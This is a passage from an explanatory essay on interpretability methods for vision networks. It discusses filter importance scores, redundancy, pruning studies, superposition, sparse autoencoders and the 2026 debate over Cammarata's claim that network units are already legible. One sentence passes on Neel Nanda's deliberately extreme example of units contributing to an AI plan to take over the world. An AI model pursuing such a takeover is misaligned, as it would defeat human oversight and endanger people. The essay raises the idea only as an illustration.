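The Shapley values are 0.5 in both networks, because the Shapley formula divides each interaction equally among the filters involved. With the maximum, filter 1 adds 1 on its own, and its half of the interaction is −0.5. With the minimum, it adds 0 on its own, and its half of the interaction is +0.5. The ridge coefficients are also the same in both networks, since the maximum and minimum of two equal numbers are equal. We therefore cannot tell from either score whether deleting filter 1 would be harmless or would remove two thirds of the total.

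Units in a trained network can back each other up. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* found two such units in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With both units removed, the network misclassified more than half of the images of one digit, although it had classified those images correctly when either unit was removed alone.

The sign of an interaction is easy to misread when the data come from removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features in groups of three from a model of single cells, which is not a convolutional network. Removing three features from the same biological pathway had 59% of the summed effect of removing each one separately. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger. The paper interprets this as evidence of redundancy and concludes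 that no component of the model needs several features at once.

The 94.1% in the three-filter example looks more like the result of features that depend on each other, or that act one after another in a chain, than of features with back-ups. When two filters back each other up, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If the network needs both, removing both does less damage than that sum, because the first removal has already done the damage.

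### Too many combinations to list

An interaction can involve any number of filters. Measuring an interaction among k filters takes 2^k runs, one for each combination of present and absent filters. ResNet-50's 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs and 2 trillion triples, so measuring even all the pairs is impractical for most purposes.

Describing interactions as shared information doesn't help separate one filter's importance from the others'. We could divide what a group of feature maps conveys about the input into parts that several maps share, parts that only one map has, and parts that appear only when we combine maps. But *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (2018) notes that this produces 166 terms for four maps and 7,579 for five. The paper instead calculates one number for a whole layer, which is positive if there is more shared information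 than information that appears only in combination, and negative if there is less. A layer with plenty of both could therefore score close to zero.

Most researchers either average over the interactions, as sampled Shapley values do, or ignore them, as an additive regression such as COAR does. Ignoring them probably explains some of the variation that Shah and colleagues' coefficients missed. *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) shows that many common scores also ignore interactions, because these scores are the diagonal entries of a table whose other entries describe what pairs of units share. The paper proposes transforming the layer first, so that the units about to be deleted no longer share any importance with the rest.

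Another option is to score groups of filters. If correlated filters are likely to back each other up, we can group them and remove them together, which would give the correct score of 1 for filters 1 and 2. This is practical because a layer has far fewer groups than combinations of filters. However, it misses back-ups that don't correlate, such as a filter that detects a zebra's stripes and another that detects its mane.

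### Duplicated filters and removable filters

"Redundant" can mean that a filter duplicates others or that the network can do without it. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, separate these two properties. They call a unit redundant if its activations are a weighted sum of those of other units in the layer, and prunable if removing it hardly changes the output. They then construct networks in which each property occurs without the other. In this simplified version, the first filter has an activation of 1, the second filter is either a copy or something unrelated, and the score is always 1:

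| Second filter | Weight of first | Weight of second | Redundant? | Score without the second filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0 | No | 1 |
| A copy | 5.5 | −4.5 | Yes | 5.5 |

In the last row, the network depends heavily on a filter that adds no information. We could still delete this copy if we changed the first filter's weight from 5.5 to 1. So when one filter perfectly duplicates another, a smaller network could compute the same function, but deleting the duplicate without adjusting the remaining weights may change the output.

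To see how common prunable and redundant units are, Casper and colleagues trained several kinds of network at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. Doubling the width nearly always more than doubled the number of each. Which grew faster depended partly on the starting weights. With one common way of setting these, wider AlexNets mostly became more tolerant of deletions, while with another their units mostly became more correlated. In both cases, the wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones.

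These are good reasons to expect redundancy in a large network, but the counts don't translate directly into numbers of filters. To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues deleted units at random until 20% of the network's answers changed, treating every position in a feature map as a separate unit. To measure redundancy, they counted the principal components needed to account for 95% of a layer's variance. The remaining 5% can still matter, as Ding and colleagues found when they deleted small components from a language model.

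Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, make a similar distinction for three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measure a channel's task relevance by its correlation with the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score. For replaceability they use two quantities, the strength of the channel's response to variation in its input and its overlap with other channels in the layer:

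overlap of channel i = average over the other channels j of −½ log(1 − r_ij²)

where r_ij is the Pearson correlation. Within layers, the rank correlation between strength of response and task relevance averaged only 0.012. In untrained networks it was about 0.7, so the separation develops during training.

When networks were pruned to the same amount of computation, strength and overlap were more reliable than task relevance at predicting which channels the network could lose. This fits the three-filter example, in which the filters most correlated with the score are the ones we can remove without loss. In VGG16, though, the size of the weights remained the best single measure.

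The overlap formula is a weak test for duplicates because it averages over the whole layer. In a layer of 512 channels, a channel that correlates at 0.99 with one other and at 0 with the rest has an overlap of 0.0038. A channel that correlates at 0.1 with all the others has a higher overlap, 0.0050, although none of them could replace it. The highest single correlation would be a better guide to exact duplicates, and regressing each channel on all the others would also catch any that are weighted sums of several.

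### Retraining after random pruning

Many pruning studies support their importance score by deleting the lowest-scoring filters, retraining the network and showing that its accuracy recovers. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) compared six such scores with choosing filters at random.

In one experiment, researchers started with a VGG16 that was 69% accurate on ImageNet. Beginning with the last convolutional layer, they removed half of the filters in each layer and retrained the network briefly before moving on to the next. After a final round of retraining on a tenth of the training images, the networks pruned by importance scores were between 54.3% and 59.3% accurate, and the randomly pruned one was 56.9% accurate. Of the scores, only the weight norm did clearly better than random pruning. When they retrained on all the images instead, accuracy was between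 66.3% and 67.6% with the scores and 67.0% with random pruning.

In ResNet-50, pruning filters at random did slightly better than pruning them by weight norm. Removing half the filters from 16 layers reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 68.3% with random selection and to 67.7% with selection by norm.

Filters can differ in importance even when one is a copy of another. Suppose a network's score is 1 × a₁ + 0 × a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of two identical filters. Deleting filter 1 reduces every score to zero. Retraining then raises filter 2's weight from 0 to 1, and the network is as good as before. Someone who saw only the final accuracy would conclude that filter 1 was unimportant, even though the original network depended on it completely.

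Accuracy after retraining measures what the remaining filters can learn to do. This is useful for making a smaller network, but it is weak evidence about what the original network used. Ghorbani and Zou ruined Inception-v3's accuracy by removing 30 particular filters. Deleting half the filters in such a network at random would almost certainly remove many like these, and the remaining filters would have to learn to replace them during retraining.

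The same problem affects *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (2022), which scores groups of neurons by the information the neurons hold only in combination. To support its choice of groups, it reports that a sub-network made of them lost little performance after retraining, but a random sub-network of the same size might have done just as well.

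Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy immediately after pruning each layer, before any further retraining, a more direct test of the scores. Pruning filters at random again reduced accuracy no more than pruning by score, except in the first four layers, where pruning by weight norm reduced it less. This casts more doubt on the scores, although the network had already adapted to losing filters in later layers before most of these measurements.

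Retraining can also hide differences between newer scores. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) tested several of them under identical conditions and found that they did about as well as simple weight norms. The number of passes through the data during retraining strongly affected accuracy. If two papers retrain for different lengths of time, readers can't tell from the final accuracies which paper's scoring method is better.

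### How far importance scores agree

We might trust a choice of filters more if several scores led to the same one. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared filter rankings in networks including VGG16 and ResNet18. Four scores based on the weights had rank correlations above 0.9 with each other in most layers. One score adds up the absolute values of a filter's weights, another adds up their squares, and the other two measure how far the filter lies from the rest of its layer.

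Agreement of this kind is poor evidence that the rankings are right, because the two scores would agree just as well on untrained filters with random weights. Huang and colleagues explain the agreement by showing that the weights in a trained layer look roughly like independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero. For filters made of random numbers drawn this way, the sum of absolute values and the square root of the sum of squares have a correlation of about 0.94.

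Scores of different types agreed much less. Huang and colleagues compared weight norms with gradient-based scores, the learned constants of batch normalisation, and measures of how often or how variably a filter activates. In some layers, most pairs of scores had rank correlations below 0.7, and a filter could be important by one score and redundant by another. Even two versions of the Taylor score disagreed in some layers.

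Huang and colleagues also looked at filters with nearly equal scores. If a score measures importance, it shouldn't matter which of these filters we delete. They removed a random 10% of the filters from each layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, retrained it, and repeated this 20 times. For the square-root score, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 72.7%, and they conclude that such scores may not represent importance.

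The experiment doesn't establish this. The range of 20 results is typically almost four times their standard deviation, so the standard deviation here is only about 0.3 points. Retraining the same pruned network 20 times with different random seeds might produce a similar spread. Running that control, or measuring accuracy before retraining, would show how much the choice of filters matters.

Comparing filters from different layers adds another source of disagreement, because scores in different layers can have very different scales. Researchers usually rescale each layer's scores before combining them. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) masked the units of a small residual network one at a time and compared the change in loss with several scores. The weight norm and the Taylor score could match the measured changes well with one rescaling method and poorly with another. A ranking of filters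 across a whole network therefore depends on how the scores are rescaled.

### Redundant filters in a radio network

A recent study shows how researchers can use a ranking to call filters redundant without testing whether they are. Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, studied a convolutional network that estimates how radio signals are distorted between moving vehicles. They scored the 256 filters at the end of each of its five residual blocks, 1,280 in total, by activation times gradient, in six simulated driving environments such as motorways and suburban streets. They classed a filter as redundant if it scored in the bottom quarter of its block in all six environments, and 232 filters (18.1%) did.

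The percentage reflects the cut-off more than the network. Every ranking has a bottom quarter, even if each filter in it is essential, so the method can class up to 25% of the filters in any network as redundant. It comes close to that limit when the six rankings agree closely, as they did here, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. If the rankings had been unrelated, we would expect less than one filter to be in the bottom quarter of all six.

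Ngorima and colleagues state that removing these filters should not reduce the network's performance, but they did not test this by removing them from the trained network. They explain that deleting filters from a block would leave its output with the wrong number of channels for the residual connection. They could easily have run the test by setting the filters' outputs to zero, which keeps the number of channels the same and requires no retraining.

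Instead, they trained narrower networks from scratch, five for each width:

| Filters per layer | Share of original width | Average increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 82% | 0.16 dB |
| 192 | 75% | 0.41 dB |
| 160 | 63% | 0.58 dB |
| 128 | 50% | 1.28 dB |
| 96 | 38% | 2.06 dB |

At 210 filters per layer, which matches the 18% reduction, the error increased by less than the variation between training runs. This result is useful for anyone who wants a smaller network, but it would have been the same if the method had labelled a different 232 filters as redundant, because the new networks contain none of the original filters. The error also rises gradually as the networks get narrower, with no obvious change at 210 to suggest that 18% is the redundant share. Ngorima and colleagues acknowledge that the scores set only the width of the smaller networks, and they list retraining from scratch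 as a limitation.

The agreement between environments shows that the scores are stable, but a stable score can still be wrong. The weight norm would give the same ranking in all six environments because it doesn't use any data.

### Rankings from different training runs

Rankings can also change when we retrain the same network. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study this for input features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. They trained models built from decision trees on 77 public datasets and found that the importance ranking was unstable across random seeds for at least 68% of the datasets.

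They also prove that some instability is unavoidable. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data. If one training run produces a model that relies more on the first, another run can produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between the two runs, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid the reversal is to leave the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues do this by averaging importance over 25 or more models, which produces ties between interchangeable features.

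Averaging is much harder for filters because we would first have to match them between networks, and many filters in the middle layers have no close match. The proof doesn't rule out a faithful ranking of the filters in a single trained network, but it limits what we can infer from that ranking about other networks trained on the same data.

Even within one training run, a ranking can depend on when training stops. Safaai and colleagues compared the channels of a ResNet-18 after 50 passes through the data and at the end of training. The rank correlation was 0.60 for strength of response and only 0.27 for task relevance. Many of the channels most associated with the task halfway through training were therefore no longer near the top at the end.

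The importance of a group of filters may be more stable across training runs than the importance of a single filter. Suppose one run gives filter 1 a slightly stronger response than filter 2, and another run does the reverse. Activation times gradient would rank a different filter first in each network, but removing both filters would lower the output by about 1 in either network.

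## Whether the filter is the right unit to explain

If the importance of a group of filters is more stable than that of any filter in it, it may be better to explain the combination than a single filter. The standard example for this view is unit 55 of layer mixed4e (4e:55) in InceptionV1, the ImageNet network in which Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for cars. The unit responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

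Polysemantic units make every filter summary harder to interpret. A high importance score for 4e:55 could come from its response to cats, to cars or to both. A strong correlation between 4e:55 and a wheel detector would do little to explain how the network recognises cats.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (things it detects in the image) than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account of this work, explains why a network would do this. With one feature per unit, 1,000 units could hold at most 1,000 features, and recognising dogs well already takes several. Combinations of units could hold many more.

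### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, u₁ and u₂, and has to represent cats, cars and boats. A cat activates the first unit, a car activates the second, and a boat activates both. The next layer can recover all three features with weighted sums followed by a ReLU:

| Picture | u₁ | u₂ | Cat: max(u₁ − u₂, 0) | Car: max(u₂ − u₁, 0) | Boat: max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
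| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the drawback of this arrangement, since the next layer responds to a cat beside a car as it would to a boat. Superposition is therefore useful only if the features that share units rarely occur together, which is why the hypothesis predicts mixtures of unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

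Each feature's direction in this layer is the list of activations it produces: (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (1, 1) for boats. Two units leave little room for more directions, but a layer of 512 units could hold thousands of features that overlap slightly, because two random directions in it typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04.

Superposition can make a ranking of units useless. Suppose 80% of the pictures show a boat, 10% a cat and 10% a car. Setting u₁ to zero makes the network miss every cat and mistake every boat for a car, so accuracy falls from 100% to 10%. Setting u₂ to zero makes it miss every car and mistake every boat for a cat, so accuracy again falls to 10% and the two units tie. Someone who had labelled u₁ "cat" would conclude that detecting cats matters enormously, although only a tenth of the pictures contain one.

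We can remove a direction instead of a unit by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Removing (1, 1) turns a boat's activations into (0, 0), so the network misses all the boats and accuracy falls by 80 points. A cat's activations become (0.5, −0.5), which the next layer still classifies as a cat, and the network still recognises cars too. Removing (1, −1) instead lowers accuracy by 20 points, because the network can no longer recognise cats or cars but still recognises boats. Scores for directions can therefore separate the boats from the cats and cars, which no score for a single unit can do.

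### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

The right directions were easy to find here because we chose them. In a trained network, researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. If x is the list of all the units' activations at one position in an image, the autoencoder approximates it by

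x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

where b is a constant, d_i is a learned direction and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i at that position. A common choice for the strength is a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU, so it is never negative. The autoencoder usually has several times more directions than the layer has units. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the direction, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

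In the example with two units, an autoencoder could represent a boat as a cat plus a car, which gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (leaving out λ). A separate direction for boats reduces this to √2 ≈ 1.41, so the penalty favours learning one. The reduction is the same whatever the reason both units are active. If cats often sat beside cars, the penalty would equally favour learning a "cat with car" direction, even if the next layer didn't use it.

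### Missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of the network that contains 4e:55. Each autoencoder had between two and eight times as many directions as its layer had units. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favouring those with strong activations, and trained the autoencoders until they had processed five billion samples.

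The autoencoder split several confusing units into simpler features. Earlier researchers had been unable to categorise unit 44 in the second layer, which the autoencoder decomposed into features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and fine stripes. A unit in the fifth layer, mixed3b, responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur.

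The paper's title refers to a family of units in mixed3b that respond to curves. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at a certain orientation, and no unit covers some of the orientations. Gorton showed the network artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known units, while others responded most strongly at the orientations that no unit covered.

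Drawn curves are a better test than a collection of photographs because they vary one property at a time. But the sum of two curve detectors can easily peak at an angle between the ones they prefer. Suppose one detector prefers 0° and another 40°, and each responds with 1 at its preferred angle, 0.8 at 20° from it and 0.4 at 40° from it. Their sum is 1.4 at 0°, 1.6 at 20° and 1.4 at 40°, so it peaks at 20°. Any layer with neighbouring curve detectors contains such a combination. To show that the network treats it as a feature, we would need to find filters in the next layer that use it.

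Gorton's most striking example, a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations, raises a similar question. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. If the next layer always treats the two curves alike, the double-curve feature better describes what the network uses.

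Gorton presents the results as examples, not as a systematic test, but thinks they represent a general trend. InceptionV1 splits each of these layers into branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton had assumed that each feature would lie within one branch. Autoencoders later trained on all of mixed3b showed that some features have as much as 80% of their weight in the branch with 5×5 filters, while others have almost none there and many seem to spread across branches. An autoencoder trained on one branch therefore misses some features. If these features are real, ranking the filters branch by branch would miss them too.

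### Writing directions and reading directions

An autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, and the accuracy of the copy is no guarantee that a direction affects the prediction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, bring the network's later layers into the search. They also argue that each concept needs two directions. The encoding direction s is the one along which the network writes the concept into its activations, and the decoding direction w is the one that reads it out again. In the simplest version of their model, the activations at one position are

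x = α · s + β · d

where α is the strength of the concept, d is the direction of some disturbance and β is the disturbance's strength. Reading along w gives

w · x = α · (w · s) + β · (w · d)

which equals α if w · s = 1 and w · d = 0. The zebra example with a suppressor filter has this form. Filter A carries stripes and brightness and filter B carries brightness alone, so in the order (A, B) stripes have the encoding direction (1, 0), brightness has the direction (1, 1), and the decoding direction for stripes is (1, −1). To estimate the encoding direction from data, Doumanoglou and colleagues use the formula that Haufe and colleagues derived for patterns, cov(x, α) / var(α).

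Taking the dot product of the direction w with the activations at each position gives a map of where the concept appears. Shifting the activations along the direction s and running the rest of the network shows how the prediction responds to more or less of the concept. Comparing this response with the response to shifts along random directions shows whether it is unusually large. Doumanoglou and colleagues use both directions to map how much a concept contributes to a class score at each position.

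One method finds decoding directions by sorting image patches into clusters, with each patch belonging to only a few. An added loss term aligns the activations where the concept detectors are uncertain with those where the network's prediction is uncertain, so directions that the network ignores fit poorly. On artificial data with known pairs of directions, the method recovered those pairs. On real vision networks, its concepts often scored substantially better for interpretability than those from two standard matrix factorization methods. The concept names come from Network Dissection.

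This work makes the choice between filters and directions less stark. Each filter in the next layer combines this layer's maps using weights that define one or more directions. The trained weights therefore give a list of directions that the network certainly uses, and a direction found by an autoencoder is more credible if it lies close to one of them.

### Good scores on random networks

A method for finding features should find fewer of them in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this for sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model explain each sampled feature, and scored the explanation by how well a model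 could use it to tell which words in a text activated the feature.

In many settings, particularly with larger models, random networks scored close to trained ones. A control that replaced every word with fresh random noise scored near chance, so the measure can detect a complete lack of structure. But text has a lot of structure, such as words that occur rarely, and a random network preserves some of it. An autoencoder can then find tidy features that come from the data rather than from anything the network has learned.

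However, the gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. Features in random networks also tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. So autoencoders can find learned features, but a high average score is poor evidence that they have. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several other methods, including some that intervene on the network, also produce plausible explanations of random networks, and they recommend testing each explanation against a stated alternative.

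For InceptionV1, the natural control is to train the same autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights. Some of the simplest features may well appear in the random copy too, because photographs have structure of their own and a random filter can respond to brightness gradients. The curve detectors are less likely to appear there, because they resemble units that emerged in training.

### The cat-and-car unit reconsidered

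Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made 4e:55 famous, now thinks that its account of such units was wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by his employer, the AI company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. In his view, a network's own units are legible building blocks, so nobody has to untangle them with a second network first.

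Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 responds to V shapes. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of noticing this. He opened a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times, wondered for a few seconds what they might have in common, and found the answer almost instantly.

The fullest description of the vision experiments outside the essay is *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Cammarata's team changed how they synthesise images that activate a unit. The usual procedure adjusts an image until the activation is as high as possible, and because ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appear whether or not the unit needs them to activate. The new procedure keeps activations close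 to those that real photographs produce.

Fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat activate unit 4e:55, while the images that push it furthest in the negative direction show round faces, balls and wheels. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also lists pool tables among the things that activate the unit, and a dobermann's face and a snail's shell among those that leave it inactive.

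These examples improve on "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect flames or pool tables. The negative examples need more care because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU, so the next layer receives the same zero from this unit for a ball as for anything else that fails to activate it. The suppressing images help to identify what the unit's incoming weights favour, but the rest of the network never receives the negative part of the response.

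高 quotes Cammarata as saying that the unit doesn't recognise cats or cars at all, which is stronger than his later position. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common underlying feature.

### Cars among the dog units

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of units for dogs. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues thought the network was storing the car signal where it would do no harm, so that later units could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination of dog units. He also says that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

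In the new account 高 reports, the supposed dog units detect whether an object faces the camera squarely, with its two sides symmetrical. Automated agents traced gradients through the circuit and removed connections to see what changed. These units add the information "facing forward" to the signal from cars, which then continues into separate circuits for cars and for dogs. Synthesised images had looked like dogs because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars. Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

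This is stronger evidence than the reinterpretation of 4e:55 because it involves interventions. It also gives a clear prediction that if a unit detects a pose, turning a car away from the camera should lower the unit's activation as much as turning a dog away does.

Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the way a unit starts with one use during training and develops related ones from it. In his example, a unit starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends along one path to other yellow things and along another to round things, and ends up responding to broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call it polysemantic. Cammarata reports that when he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the units he found hardest to interpret, they had developed reasonable, related uses.

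### Legible layers and smaller layers

The original researchers found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. Cammarata says that 99–100% of the units there are easily interpretable after architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A single unit covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large versions have separate units for particular kinds.

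OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* reported in 2021 that most units it examined in a large ResNet, trained to match images with text, were readily interpretable. One unit responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the character Spider-Man. These inputs are clearly related, so the unit fits recursive generalisation well. But even with so many interpretable units, OpenAI warned that a simple analysis of single units couldn't completely document the model's behaviour.

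How much the 99–100% figure means depends on what counts as easily interpretable. In his audits of language models, Cammarata acknowledges that the share of units with one main function changes with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what the auditor considers "one thing". He treats a single score as a rough guide and included one because early readers wanted a number. The same choices affect any such count in a vision network.

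Better tools and better architecture could also both contribute to the rise. For a single old language model, Hindustan Times reports a share of 1.7% in 2023 and about 70% in a recent random sample of 500 units. The model hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the tools or the criteria. For InceptionV1, Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, which suggests the architecture matters too. Applying the old and new tools to both the old and new architectures, with one fixed criterion, would show how much each contributes.

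高 describes a more direct test of superposition, in which Cammarata cut layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 units to ten and trained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual connection, so signals can't bypass it. If a shortage of units caused superposition, the ten units should have been uninterpretable mixtures of features. Instead, they were all interpretable but broader. One unit for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two units covered the many kinds of circle.

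The result counts against the simplest version of superposition, in which a crowded layer must mix unrelated things. But a crowded network can also drop features, which leaves less to store and should lower accuracy. The mixing might also be visible only in combinations of units. If a simple classifier could recover 30 rarely occurring features from the ten activations at a single position, some of those features would have to share units, however clear each unit looked on its own. The classifier would have to use only one position because activity across several positions can reveal a curve's angle without any sharing.

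Cammarata also compared units with the features that sparse autoencoders extract, and reports that the features responded to a range of things several times broader than the original units did. Cammarata infers that the autoencoders may have created many of the features they seemed to find. In Gorton's fur example, by contrast, the features were narrower than the unit. Both findings could be right, since the breadth of a feature depends on λ, the number of directions and the layer.

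Goodfire has promised a technical companion paper, which will give details of the experiments on language models, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026). The paper had not been published when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* covered the dispute. The vision claims therefore rest mainly on the essay, although Cammarata has put the modified network online for others to browse.

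### Does a unit have one theme?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata's essay contains a partial reply. He thinks the exact line between one meaning and two matters little, and that the reason several things share a unit matters more. He would describe a unit with two or three related meanings as one unit with a few grouped meanings.

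Nanda's objection is persuasive because a determined observer can find a theme in almost any set of images. Cats and cars, for example, both have shiny round parts, are often photographed outdoors and face the viewer. The V shape seems a better explanation than these, but Cammarata found it after looking at the images it is meant to explain.

Predictions on new images would test whether the theme is real. One person would get the phrase "V shapes" and another "cat faces and car fronts", and each would predict the unit's activation for every image. The images should cover the whole range of activations, as Gorton's did, because a theme that fits the strongest responses can fail on the weaker ones. Plain drawings of Vs with different angles and cats with the outline of the face hidden would also help. A third group would predict the activations of random mixtures of units, using themes found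 in the same way. If their predictions were just as accurate, having a theme would not distinguish single units from random mixtures.

Training the network several times could show whether the uses of a unit belong together. Under superposition, a network can combine unrelated features in many almost equally good ways, so cats and cars should share a unit in one training run and not in the next. If a V shape connects them, the same pairing should recur across runs. Li and colleagues found no close match for most of the middle-layer filters they compared between AlexNets, so some groupings vary. But that comparison didn't distinguish between networks that combine unrelated things at random and networks that divide up related things in different ways.

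### Does the theme predict what the unit does?

A theme can fit a unit and still leave out much of its behaviour. Suppose 4e:55 has an activation of 8 for a cat's face, 7 for the front of a car, 3 for a V-shaped flame and 0 for a ball. The theme "V shapes" separates the first three images from the last. But if the flame's V is as sharp as the cat's, the theme predicts about the same activation for both, while the unit's actual activation is more than twice as high for the cat. The revision of 30 October allows for such a case, since it accepts that the unit still detects cats and cars.

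Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that although researchers may understand some of what a unit does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have understood all of it.

We could measure the completeness by replacing the unit's activations with the values that its theme predicts and running the rest of the network. The share of the unit's effect that the theme accounts for is

1 − (loss with predicted values − original loss) / (loss with the mean − original loss)

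Suppose the original loss is 1.00, replacing the unit with its mean raises it to 1.10, and replacing it with predictions from "V shapes" raises it to 1.08. The theme then accounts for only 20% of what the unit contributes. Heap and colleagues used a similar measure for autoencoders. Such a measure would allow a fair comparison between describing a layer by its units and describing it by directions.

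Another useful check is to remove 4e:55 and measure the damage to individual classes. If the V-shape theme is right, the removal should affect cats, cars and some of the ImageNet classes for bullet trains, fireboats and pool tables. If it affected only cats and cars, the older description would predict the unit's effects better, even if the V shape explained how the unit came to respond to both.

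### Are units enough to explain a decision?

In the example with cats, cars and boats, the correct labels for the units are "cat or boat" and "car or boat". Someone who had only these labels couldn't say how the network recognises a boat. They would also need the next layer's weights, which show that a boat requires both units at once. Nanda illustrates this with a deliberately extreme example, in which a unit for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a unit for socks. HeadTopics also reports his view that a full understanding has to explain how units connect into circuits.

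Cammarata agrees that connections matter, and he describes studying units and circuits together. The disagreement is about how much legible units help in understanding the rest of the network. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His estimate concerns networks vastly larger than InceptionV1, so it could be right even if every unit in a small image classifier had a clear theme.

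Cammarata answers the problem of scale by arguing that each unit a researcher understands constrains the explanation of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so the work should get easier as it goes on. This might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls that hope highly speculative. Researchers could use his own modified network to test whether the work gets easier. If it does, those who already have explanations for half the units should explain a new one faster, and predict its effects more accurately, than those who start with none.

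In ordinary vision networks, a small set of units can support some decisions, but directions can describe a whole layer more compactly. Bau, Zhu and colleagues' network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with only 20 units almost as well as with all of them. Raghu and colleagues preserved far more accuracy by keeping 25 directions than by keeping 25 neurons.

A fair comparison would limit both kinds of explanation to the same size. One team could use 20 units and the weights between them to describe how the network recognises a class, and another could use 20 directions. Both would then predict how the class score changes when someone edits the photographs, for example by turning a car upside down or covering its wheels, or deletes a part of the network that neither team chose. If the team with units did as well on most classes, researchers could explain those decisions without an autoencoder.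 If it did consistently worse, units could still have clear themes, but researchers would need directions to explain the decisions.

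## Whether global summaries help people predict and correct a network

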